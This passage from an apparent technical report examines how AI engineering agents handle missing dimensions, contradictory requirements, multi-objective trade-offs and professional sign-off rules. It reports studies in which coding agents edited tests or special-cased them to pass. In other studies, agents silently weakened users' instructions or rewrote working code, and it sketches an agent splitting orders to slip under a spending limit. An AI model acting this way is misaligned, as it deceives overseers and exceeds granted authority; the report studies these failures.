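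### ProCAD: asking about dimensions

ProCAD, the system in *Clarify Before You Draw*, uses two agents to build a part from a written description. A clarifying agent looks for missing or conflicting dimensions, asks the user about them and writes a corrected specification. If the description omits the radius of an inner circle, for example, the agent asks for it. A coding agent then turns the specification into a program in CadQuery, a Python-based language for 3D models.

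The researchers define the clarifying agent's reward as

R = −CD − λC

CD is the Chamfer distance, which measures shape error by how far points on each shape lie from the nearest point on the other. C is the burden on the user, such as the number of rounds or the length of the messages, and λ is the weight given to that burden. A question is worth asking if it is expected to reduce the shape error by more than λ times the burden it adds. This is the same rule as in the bracket example, but in different units.

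The researchers assume that users answer every clear question correctly. Further rounds of questions would then only add to the burden, so the best policy is either to accept the description at once or to ask everything in a single message and then accept. They trained the agent to imitate example conversations that follow this policy, rather than training it on the reward.

The researchers built their training data from existing CadQuery programs by having GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each part in words. They kept a description if GPT-5-mini could rebuild the part from it alone, and sent parts that failed three times to human experts. This produced about 10,000 descriptions. GPT-5-mini then spoiled some of them by removing dimensions or adding conflicting ones, and the researchers kept a spoiled description only if it raised the coding agent's shape error at least tenfold.

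The clarifying agent trained on 6,063 descriptions, about half of them complete. The test set had 1,000 complete descriptions, 1,065 with missing dimensions and 404 with conflicting ones. These gaps all involve dimensions, so each has a large effect on the part. The test also provides no drawings or standards, so it doesn't measure how the agent handles apparent gaps that those documents would fill.

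The table compares ProCAD with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. Shape error is the Chamfer distance times 1,000, and a CAD model is invalid if its program does not produce a usable part.

| Clarifying agent | Coding agent | Mean shape error | Median shape error | Invalid models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% |
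| Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Using ProCAD instead of Sonnet as both the clarifying agent and the coding agent lowered the mean shape error by 79.9% and the share of invalid CAD models from 4.8% to 0.9%. The clarifying agent accounted for most of the improvement in shape, and the coding agent for most of the reduction in invalid models. The median error hardly changed, so better questions mainly helped with a minority of parts that would otherwise have gone badly wrong. When Sonnet worked alone and asked no questions, the mean error was 7.80 and 14.6% of the models were invalid.

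The evidence for the assumption about users is much weaker. In the main test, an LLM played the user. In another test, on 100 parts, people wrote the vague descriptions and answered the questions. With ProCAD's coding agent in both cases, the mean error was 1.28 when ProCAD asked the questions and 9.72 when Sonnet did, but 12.2% of the CAD models were invalid either way. The people had the correct dimensions in front of them, so the test shows that ProCAD can cope with human wording but doesn't show what happens when a user gives a wrong answer.

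About half of the faulty descriptions in the main test have one faulty dimension, and the other half have two. If users gave the right value 90% of the time, then by a rough calculation about 14% of these parts would still have at least one wrong dimension. ProCAD would build them anyway, because it always accepts after one round of answers. A safer agent would check each answer against the other dimensions and ask again if, say, the user wanted a 12 mm hole in a 10 mm flange.

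### HiL-Bench: asking about real blockers

ProCAD receives the whole description at the start. In HiL-Bench, the software and database benchmark from Trinh and colleagues, agents come across gaps as they work. A blocker is a gap that the agent cannot resolve from what it has access to, and selective escalation means asking about blockers and nothing else.

The benchmark's 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers, with three to five in each task. Missing information makes up 42% of them, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictory requirements 22%. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another involves "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from user to user.

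Each blocker has to meet seven criteria. For example, the answer must not appear in the task's files, and the agent must be unlikely to guess it. A blocker whose answer is a common default, such as three retries, does not qualify because an experienced programmer would guess it. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given the answers to all its blockers.

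The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. An LLM behind the tool compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question", as it also does when the question is too broad.

The main measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall:

- Precision = relevant questions / all questions
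- Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers. It resolves four of the blockers, so its recall is 80% (4 of 5) but its precision is 8% (4 of 50). Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 14.5%.

Ask-F1 does not account for how much time a question or a mistake takes up. An agent that asked one good question on the same task and missed the other four blockers would score 33%. Suppose each question takes half an hour and each missed blocker wastes 40 hours, as in the bracket example. The agent with 50 questions would use up 25 + 40 = 65 hours, and the agent with one question 0.5 + 160 = 160.5 hours. Where mistakes waste this much time, a firm should give recall much more weight than Ask-F1 does.

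### The results in April 2026

Trinh and colleagues tested four models and counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
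| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 39.3% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts. It has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved. A design brief with several gaps poses the same problem, because an agent that is likely to notice each gap will still usually miss at least one.

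The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed missing information and confidently applied wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that the task's documentation stated did not exist. Gemini asked many broad questions on the database tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so better detection of gaps would not have been enough.

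*Ambig-DS* (2026) finds a similar weakness in data-science agents. When a task did not specify what to predict or how to score the prediction, agents tended to choose a plausible option that the user had not intended. Giving the agents a tool that answered their questions recovered much of the lost performance, but they could not reliably tell when to use it.

Training can improve how well a model asks about missing or ambiguous requirements. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A question that targeted a blocker earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost the model 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks in one field, it had higher precision, recall and pass rates on 30 new tasks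 in the same field. Training on database tasks also helped with software repair, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller.

These rewards imply a threshold for asking questions. In a task with four blockers, an agent earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 for finding a new one, so asking raises its expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A firm whose mistakes cost 80 times as much as a question would want a much lower threshold, which it could set by reducing the penalty.

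### The leaderboard in December 2026

Newer models do much better. On Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and Grok 4.7 scored 76.00. These numbers are unlabeled, but their margins of error are consistent with pass rates over 300 tasks. The leaderboard's explanatory text still lists Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%.

The scores are not comparable with those from April. Opus 4.6 now scores 38.33 instead of 24, while GPT-5.4's score has hardly changed, from 9 to 9.67. In the current list, though, the best models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

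If the score is still the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, a model could reach 79% by resolving each of four blockers 80% of the time. The best models may therefore still miss up to about one blocker in five on a single attempt. An engineer who runs a design task once would not have the other two attempts.

The list also doesn't show how many questions each model asked. Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent avoids asking questions when a brief is complete. Yang and Wang's 50 briefs do, because 40 are complete. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 59 questions, 45 of them about 26 of the complete briefs. Claude Opus 5.5, with the same tools and similar instructions, asked only seven questions and delivered four wrong specifications, two of which contained a guessed load. The two models have similar scores on the HiL-Bench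 leaderboard (62.33 and 59.00), but an engineer would get far more interruptions from GPT-6.1 Sol and more undetected errors from Claude Opus 5.5.

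## Conflicting requirements and competing goals

Even a brief that states every value clearly can leave the agent stuck if the values contradict each other. Contradictions make up 22% of the blockers that Trinh and colleagues planted in HiL-Bench. Some are mistakes that a single answer can fix, but in design work the customer may have meant both statements.

If no design can meet all the requirements, the problem is infeasible, and someone has to change a requirement. If many designs meet them but the lighter ones bend more, the requirements can stay as they are, and someone has to judge how much extra mass a stiffer part is worth.

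### A bar that cannot meet its brief

Suppose an agent has to size a solid aluminium cantilever, a bar that sticks out from a wall and carries a load at its free end. The bar is 200 mm long and 40 mm wide, and the load is 500 N. The brief limits the deflection at the tip to 1 mm, the mass to 0.30 kg, the stress to 150 MPa and the thickness to 25 mm.

Only the thickness h is free. Standard beam theory gives the deflection as

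δ = 4FL³/(Ebh³)

where F is the load, L the length, b the width and E the stiffness of the material, 70 GPa for aluminium. Solving for the thickness at the deflection limit gives

h³ = 4 × 500 × 0.2³ / (70 × 10⁹ × 0.04 × 0.001) = 5.71 × 10⁻⁶ m³

so h is 17.9 mm. Aluminium has a density of 2,700 kg/m³, so the bar's mass is 2,700 × 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.0179 = 0.39 kg, which is over the limit. Working from the mass limit instead, the thickness is 0.30 / (2,700 × 0.2 × 0.04) = 0.0139 m, and a bar of 13.9 mm deflects 2.1 mm.

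| Requirement | Thickness it allows |
|---|---|
| Deflection at most 1 mm | 17.9 mm or more |
| Mass at most 0.30 kg | 13.9 mm or less |
| Stress at most 150 MPa | 10.0 mm or more |
| Thickness at most 25 mm | 25 mm or less |

The smallest set of requirements that cannot hold together is the deflection limit and the mass limit. Relaxing the stress or thickness limit would not help, so the agent has no reason to raise either with the engineer. It can offer these options:

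| Option | Design | Mass | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the mass limit | 17.9 mm aluminium bar | 0.39 kg | 1.0 mm |
| Relax the deflection limit | 13.9 mm aluminium bar | 0.30 kg | 2.1 mm |
| Change the material | 20.7 mm magnesium alloy bar | 0.29 kg | 1.0 mm |
| Change the section | Aluminium tube, 40 × 25 mm, 2 mm walls | 0.13 kg | 0.8 mm |

Steel would be worse. It is three times as stiff as aluminium, but a steel bar that met the deflection limit would have a mass of 0.78 kg.

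The tube meets all four limits easily. If the brief never asked for a solid bar, the agent introduced that restriction itself, and there is no conflict to escalate. If the brief asked for solid aluminium, perhaps because other parts screw into it, the material and the solid section are requirements too. The conflict then involves four requirements, because dropping any one of them makes a design possible.

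The answer therefore depends on what the agent treats as fixed. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) separates fixed background constraints from the user's requirements. A conflict is a set of user requirements that cannot all be met under the background constraints. It is minimal if removing any one requirement makes it possible to meet the rest.

### How software finds the conflict

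A model of a whole product can have hundreds of constraints, so engineers use software to find which ones conflict. Makers of optimisation solvers call a minimal conflict an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS). *OptiChat* (2025), which describes an LLM assistant for optimisation models, uses the same term.

The simplest method is to remove one constraint at a time and solve the problem again. The constraint goes back in if a solution appears and otherwise stays out. For the bar, removing the stress limit and then the thickness limit still leaves no solution, so both stay out. Removing either of the other two constraints makes a design possible, so those two form the conflict.

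That takes one test per constraint. QuickXplain, Junker's 2004 algorithm, usually needs far fewer because it splits the list in half. If the first half alone has no solution, one test is enough to discard the second half. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the constraints in the second half that conflict with the first, and then the constraints in the first half that conflict with those. For a conflict of k constraints among n, it needs at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. Finding two conflicting constraints among 500 takes up to 36 tests instead of 500. If each test were a one-hour simulation, the search would take up to a day and a half instead of three weeks.

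Both methods need a reliable test of whether a solution exists. The formula for the bar provides one, as do solvers for linear models. When a design depends on finite element runs, a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. It should then report only that it found no design, since one may still exist.

A problem may also contain several conflicts. Gurobi, which makes a widely used solver, warns that an infeasible model can have more than one IIS and that its software may not return the smallest. If the space around the bar limited its thickness to 15 mm, the deflection limit would conflict with the thickness limit as well as the mass limit, and raising the mass limit would no longer be enough. The agent should therefore solve the problem again with each option before offering it.

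### Why finding a conflict does not settle it

The agent may have caused the conflict itself, for example by entering a length in the wrong unit. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes an agent that builds optimisation models for businesses, distinguishes such modelling errors from constraints that truly contradict each other. ORPilot currently treats every infeasible result as an error and has the LLM revise the model and try again. This works for modelling errors but wastes time on real contradictions. The paper proposes a classifier to tell the two apart and, for real contradictions, a message naming the conflicting constraints so that the user can relax one.

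An IIS shows which constraints conflict, but not why. In an example from *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026), a factory's capacity might conflict with its stock equations because someone understated the capacity, overstated the demand or entered the wrong delivery time, and each mistake needs a different repair. *OptiRepair* planted errors like these in supply-chain models and tested whether 22 commercial LLMs could repair them. On average, the LLMs made 27.6% of the infeasible problems solvable, and about a quarter of the solvable results broke basic supply-chain theory. Raising a capacity limit, for instance, can let a plant order ten times what it can physically handle. Two small models trained for the task made 97.2% of the problems solvable, so the commercial LLMs' low rate reflects a lack of training more than a basic limit.

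Each error planted in *OptiRepair* had a known correct repair. When real requirements contradict each other, there is no correct repair until someone decides what to give up. The agents could not ask a person to make that decision, because they could only query the solver, change the model or submit.

Software can choose a repair automatically, but the choice depends on how it measures the size of a change. Gurobi's solver can compute the smallest change that makes a model solvable, but someone has to specify the metric. The bar's requirements can be met by raising either the mass limit by 0.086 kg or the deflection limit by 1.13 mm. If the program compares the raw numbers with deflection in millimetres, it relaxes the mass limit, because 0.086 is less than 1.13. With deflection in metres, it compares 0.086 with 0.00113 and relaxes the deflection limit instead. Neither choice takes account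 of what the customer needs. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) likewise criticizes most repair methods for seeking minimal adjustments and often overlooking what the user prefers.

Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* leaves the user to decide how to resolve a conflict between requirements. In its example, a factory can make 10 units of a product today, but two customers need 8 and 5. The planner cannot change today's capacity, so the software treats it as fixed and reports the two demands as the conflict. The software cannot determine which customer would mind a delay, so the planner decides whether to buy extra units, delay an order or pay a penalty for falling short.

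An agent that has found a conflict is in the same position. It can prove that the mass and deflection limits clash and work out what each option would require, but it can't tell from the proof why the customer set either limit. The mass limit might come from a contract and the deflection limit from a colleague's rough guess, or the other way round. If either limit protects people, even the engineer may not be free to waive it.

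### When many designs qualify

Suppose the engineer keeps the solid aluminium bar but loosens the limits to 0.50 kg for mass and 3 mm for deflection. Every thickness from 12.4 to 23.1 mm now meets the requirements, and the engineer would like both the mass and the deflection to be as low as possible.

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates. For the solid bars, mass m and deflection δ lie on the curve

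δ = 0.0576/m³

with m in kilograms and δ in millimetres. All of them are on the front, because making a bar thinner always increases its deflection. If tubes were allowed, the one in the table above would dominate every solid bar lighter than 0.42 kg. An agent can discard dominated designs without asking anyone, provided that it knows all the objectives. If cost also matters, a cheap solid bar may belong on the front after all.

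The agent also has to exclude designs that break a requirement, however well they score on the objectives. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), an LLM chose robot parts directly from catalogues. Some of its designs scored well on the objective but broke requirements that depend on several parts at once, such as a motor's power or a robot's endurance and payload.

To pick one bar from the front, many programs add the objectives together with weights. The weights amount to an exchange rate between grams and millimetres, and the rate determines the design:

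| 1 mm of deflection is as bad as | Best thickness | Mass | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 14.1 mm | 0.30 kg | 2.0 mm |
| 100 g | 16.8 mm | 0.36 kg | 1.2 mm |
| 200 g | 20.0 mm | 0.43 kg | 0.7 mm |

The physics does not determine which row is best. Choosing one is a value judgement about what the bar is for, and an agent that reports only "the optimal thickness is 16.8 mm" hides that judgement.

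Equal weights also hide a choice about how to trade mass against deflection. An agent might divide each objective by its limit, so that both run from 0 to 1, and add the results. With limits of 0.50 kg and 3 mm, 1 mm of deflection then counts as much as 167 g of mass, and the best bar has a mass of 0.41 kg and deflects 0.8 mm. That bar would still qualify if the engineer tightened the deflection limit to 1.5 mm, but 1 mm would then count as much as 333 g, and the same method would choose a bar of 0.49 kg.

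### Finding out what the engineer prefers

Few engineers could state an exchange rate between grams and millimetres if an agent asked for one. Choosing between two actual designs is easier. If the workshop stocks plate in whole millimetres, 11 thicknesses qualify, from 13 to 23 mm. The agent could start in the middle:

- 17 mm: 0.37 kg, deflects 1.16 mm
- 18 mm: 0.39 kg, deflects 0.98 mm

If the engineer prefers the 18 mm bar, the agent drops everything thinner and compares two neighbouring thicknesses near the middle of what remains. It needs at most four answers to find the best of the 11. This works if the engineer has one favourite thickness and likes the others less the further they are from it, which is a reasonable assumption for a simple trade-off like this one.

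Asking what the bar is for can be even quicker. If the engineer knows that the attached pump starts to leak when the tip moves more than 1.2 mm, the agent can treat deflection as a requirement again and choose the lightest bar that meets it, at 16.8 mm. The agent can also stop asking once every remaining preference leads to the same plate.

With three or more objectives, the designs no longer lie along a single line, so the halving method does not apply directly. The agent can still use each of the engineer's answers to rule out exchange rates. If the engineer accepts 22 g of extra mass to remove 0.18 mm of deflection, then removing 1 mm must be worth at least about 120 g to that engineer.

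### Arrow's theorem and the search for a neutral rule

An agent could try to avoid the value judgement by giving each criterion one vote. Suppose it is choosing between three brackets.

| Bracket | Mass | Deflection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 kg | 1.5 mm | €40 |
| B | 0.30 kg | 0.5 mm | €60 |
| C | 0.40 kg | 1.0 mm | €20 |

A beats B on mass and cost, B beats C on mass and deflection, and C beats A on deflection and cost. If each criterion counts as one vote, every option loses to one of the others. The agent chooses C if it compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, but it chooses A if it starts with B and C. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies voting theory to rankings of AI models, traces the problem to Condorcet's work on voters in 1785.

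The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other voting rules cannot escape such difficulties either. George Hazelrigg, an engineer, argued in 1996 that the theorem undermines design methods that combine the preferences of a group of customers. With design criteria in place of customers, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are at least three designs and at least two criteria, and each criterion ranks the designs.
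2. The rule for combining the criteria uses only these rankings, because kilograms and millimetres have no common unit.
3. The rule gives a consistent overall ranking, without circles, whatever the separate rankings are.
4. If every criterion ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
5. The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and adding or removing C does not affect it.
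6. With more than two options, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) state Arrow's result, only a dictatorship meets these conditions. In design terms, the overall ranking always follows one criterion, such as mass.
7. A rule that always follows one criterion is not neutral, so no neutral rule exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting a premise. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in 1999 that choosing a design on several criteria is a different problem from combining the wishes of several people. Arrow used rankings because it is hard to compare how strongly different people feel, as *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) explains. But one engineer can judge that 1 mm of deflection is as bad as 100 g of mass, so premise 2 fails.

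Fixed exchange rates remove the circle. If 1 mm is as bad as 100 g and €10 is as bad as 50 g, brackets A, B and C score 550, 650 and 600 g, and A is best because it has the lowest score. If €10 is instead as bad as 100 g, the scores are 750, 950 and 700 g, and C is best.

*Beyond Arrow* describes another solution, dropping premise 3 and requiring the rule to work only for rankings with a certain structure. For example, if several people are choosing a bar thickness, and each has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no circles. Agreement that less mass, less deflection and lower cost are better does not guarantee this, because the three brackets form a circle under those same criteria.

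Scott and Antonsson's reply is convincing when one engineer makes the decision. It shows that a sensible compromise exists, but only after a person has supplied the exchange rates between the goals. Hazelrigg's argument implies that an agent that picks a compromise by itself is using a rule that breaks one of the conditions, while Scott and Antonsson's implies that it is inventing exchange rates the engineer should have supplied. Either way, the agent may recommend a compromise, but it should not present it as the objectively best design.

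When the customer, the workshop and the maintenance team disagree about the exchange rates between goals, Arrow's original problem of combining different people's preferences returns. The agent can show which designs each group's rates would favour, and one bracket may suit all of them. If none does, someone has to decide whose preferences count most.

### What agents do with contradictory instructions

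Researchers have studied agents' reactions to contradictions mostly in software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification or each other. For example, a pair of tests might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions gave the specification priority over the tests and told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification.

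OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the repair tasks with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned whatever it expected. A design agent could do the equivalent by measuring the deflection somewhere other than the tip to meet the 1 mm limit. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9%, though the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The prompt's wording also affected the results. On simpler tasks, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest.

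More recent models behave better, at least in a small test. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave three models seven tasks from the same benchmark and forbade them to edit the tests. When the agents faced only the contradiction, without any false permission or reports of what other agents had done, none of them edited the tests. But whether they escalated depended on the model and the instructions:

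| Model | Escalated under Zhang's strict instructions | Escalated under the benchmark's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 of 13 runs | 0 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 of 8 runs | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 12 runs | 0 of 4 |

The strict instructions explicitly put the tests off limits. The benchmark's wording told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, and the agent could escalate to a human in both cases. An agent can follow an instruction to stop without handing the decision to anyone, so an engineering firm that wants to hear about conflicts should tell the agent to report them to a named person.

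An agent can notice a conflict and still settle it alone. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file required one convention and the existing code used another. They then asked two agents to add a feature, with and without a sentence telling the agent to follow the code and report any inconsistency.

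| Agent | Sentence added | Runs that reported the conflict | Choices that followed the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 79 of 80 | 7.5% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 80 of 80 | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | No | 2 of 80 | 0.8% |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 80 of 80 | 88.3% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code almost always mentioned the conflict in its final reply, but only after it had followed the file. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute this to training, in which models learn to give instructions priority over text they read through a tool. This protects them from malicious text in files and web pages.

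The added sentence worked because a person had decided which source should take precedence. The same rule would be wrong for a company whose stress procedure is up to date but whose analysis scripts are outdated. An engineering firm would need to rank its own documents, such as placing the current drawing above an earlier analysis, and have the agent ask about conflicts the ranking does not cover.

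Reporting a conflict is also useful because otherwise the next agent will run into it too. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) examined 732 runs on projects whose instructions were outdated, corrected or deleted. Agents generally recovered from the errors that outdated instructions caused, but none corrected the file.

Contradictions in written instructions are harder to find automatically than those in a mathematical model. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) used a program to search real instruction files and found 28 apparent conflicts, but a researcher confirmed only 16. One of the confirmed files gave two different folders for new components. A firm can trust a solver's proof that two numerical limits conflict, but it should expect false alarms from a search of its written procedures.

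A user may also contradict the project's records. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 coding-agent set-ups, partly on what they do when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Some went along without mentioning the contradiction, although few ever took a shortcut and reported unfinished work as done.

Some agents also depart from clear instructions that they seem to disagree with. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. The study used business documents, and a silent change to a number is easier to catch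 in a design. For example, a routine check of a finished bar will show that it weighs 0.39 kg against a limit of 0.30 kg. But if the agent also writes the specification and raises the limit there, the bar will pass.

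## Decisions a person must make however confident the agent is

However confident an agent is, it has to ask before spending the company's money if nobody has given it the right to do so. Suppose it has designed a plastic pump cover and is ready to order the steel mould, which costs €80,000 and would be scrap if the design were wrong. If the agent is 99.95% sure of the design, and its confidence is accurate, ordering without asking loses €40 on average. Half an hour of an engineer's time might cost €50, so the inequality from the bracket example would justify ordering without asking if the agent had the right to spend the money.

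Authority is the right to make a decision on someone else's behalf. Whoever holds that right must grant it, however accurate the agent is. A graduate engineer who has never made a mistake still can't sign off on a bridge design. Similarly, a good record may persuade a firm to let its agent order moulds, but the agent has no authority to order them until the firm grants it.

### Which decisions to reserve for a person

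The decisions usually proposed for a person to make are those that are irreversible, could endanger the public, exceed the agent's budget or access, or waive a requirement, but each of these criteria is harder to apply than it looks.

An action that an agent can undo may become irreversible because of what happens next. For example, an agent can reverse an edit to a CAD file in seconds by restoring the old version. But if the company's system sends the current file to the toolmaker every evening, and the toolmaker starts cutting steel the next morning, a change to a wall thickness at 5 pm becomes permanent unless somebody checks it overnight. A rule based only on whether the agent can undo its own action would allow the edit. The firm should instead trace what happens to the file and require a person's approval at the last step that someone can still reverse, which here is the release to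 the toolmaker. The agent can edit freely before that point. Some irreversible actions need no approval, such as bending a €5 test strip until it breaks.

When public safety is at stake, the difficult case is a change that appears to make things safer. An agent might find that a plate on a footbridge drawing is too thin and replace it with a thicker one. The agent may be right about the plate, but a stiffer plate can put more load on the bolts around it, and the drawing would still carry the signature of an engineer who hadn't approved the change. *Model Rules* (2022), a template that the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) offers to US licensing boards, requires a licensed engineer to take charge of such a revision and sign it. The agent should still report the thin plate at once, since a warning doesn't commit anyone to a new design.

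An agent should add up everything it spends for the same purpose when applying a spending limit. If it may spend €500 per order and needs a €1,200 fatigue test, it could place three orders of €400, but the firm presumably set the limit so that a person would review larger commitments. Similarly, a password that the agent finds in an old script may open a supplier's database, but the agent still needs permission to use it.

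An agent can waive a requirement just by rounding a number. Suppose the stress limit is 150 MPa and the simulation gives 150.4. The part passes if the stress is rounded to a whole number. The agent is only applying the requirement if the company's procedure is to round stresses to whole megapascals, but it has relaxed the limit if it chose the rounding itself. The aluminium may not yield until well above 200 MPa, but the limit may include a margin for loads the agent doesn't know about. A finer mesh might show whether the part meets the limit. If that doesn't resolve it, the agent should ask whoever set the limit.

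Irreversible and dangerous decisions are reserved for people partly because of the harm a mistake could do, so a firm may reasonably let the agent make some of them as it builds a good record. Decisions about budgets, access and requirements belong to particular people. A good record gives those people a reason to delegate, but the agent has no authority to make the decisions until they do.

### Who may seal a drawing

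Professional licensing is the most developed system for reserving engineering decisions. In the United States, a licensed engineer takes responsibility for a final drawing, calculation or report by adding a seal, a signature and a date. The engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines as "direct control and personal supervision". In its rules, NCEES sets four conditions, and the engineer has to meet and document all of them:

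1. The client requests the work from the engineer or the engineer's firm.
2. The engineer supervises the preparation of the documents and contributes to them before they are complete.
3. The engineer reviews the final documents.
4. The engineer has the authority to make any necessary changes to the final documents, and makes them.

An agent cannot seal engineering documents, because only a person who has met the education, experience and examination requirements can hold a licence. It can still produce drafts, since working drawings need no seal if a large notice marks them as preliminary and not for construction. A licensed engineer's approval is therefore needed only for the final version.

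The agent should not have access to the engineer's digital signature either. Under the same rules, the signature must be under the engineer's sole control and become invalid if anyone changes the document afterwards. Fraudulent seals have already become more common, partly through work-for-hire websites, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). The committee that reviewed the sealing rules saw a need to update them but recommended no change until NCEES settles on further security measures.

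These rules do not cover all design work. NCEES counts the design of products and machines as engineering if it could affect public health, safety or welfare, but many states let a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence. So for much mechanical design, the manufacturer has to decide at which points a human must sign off.

### Whether checking the finished work is enough

An engineer who first sees a design after the agent has finished it may meet the third and fourth conditions but fails the second. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional body, requires the engineer to be active in the work from conception to completion. It explicitly excludes reviewing documents afterwards without involvement in the design.

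NSPE's ethics board applied this to AI in a hypothetical case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A uses AI tools to draft a report on groundwater contamination and to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checks the report's main facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

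The board accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out citations. It found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge. The board held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

The report shows how much involvement may be enough. An AI tool wrote the first draft, but the engineer had monitored the site for over a year, chosen the source material, refined the prompts and checked the result. The board compares using AI to giving an intern a problem, where the engineer sets out guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations and accepts the result only after understanding it.

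By that standard, both GKN engineers would probably qualify if the US rules applied to them. Even the one who delegated the whole task approved the agent's plan first, and so had a say in the work before it was complete. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues similarly require engineers to review the plans and sign off the outputs of any such system. The agent may organise the work but not exercise engineering judgement.

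If the engineer in charge becomes unavailable, NCEES allows a successor to take over, but the successor must redo all the professional services, including the calculations and building code research, and can keep only non-professional work such as drafting. The rule concerns human predecessors, but it seems the closest guide for an engineer taking over a design that an agent has already finished. Following it would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

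Some states ask for more. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, calls for engineers to oversee all the data that goes into the AI and to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. How demanding this is depends on what "reproduce" means. An engineer could not repeat by hand the search that set about 1,650 values in the stent, but could run a conventional stress analysis of the finished stent and confirm that it performs as the agent reported. The GKN set-up makes this easier because the agent leaves a script that an engineer can read and rerun through the same verified tools.

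Other definitions put more weight on the final examination. New Mexico's statute, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, describes responsible charge as responsibility for directing, controlling and supervising work to ensure that a licensed professional has critically examined it. Even under this definition, the engineer has to direct the work as well as inspect it.

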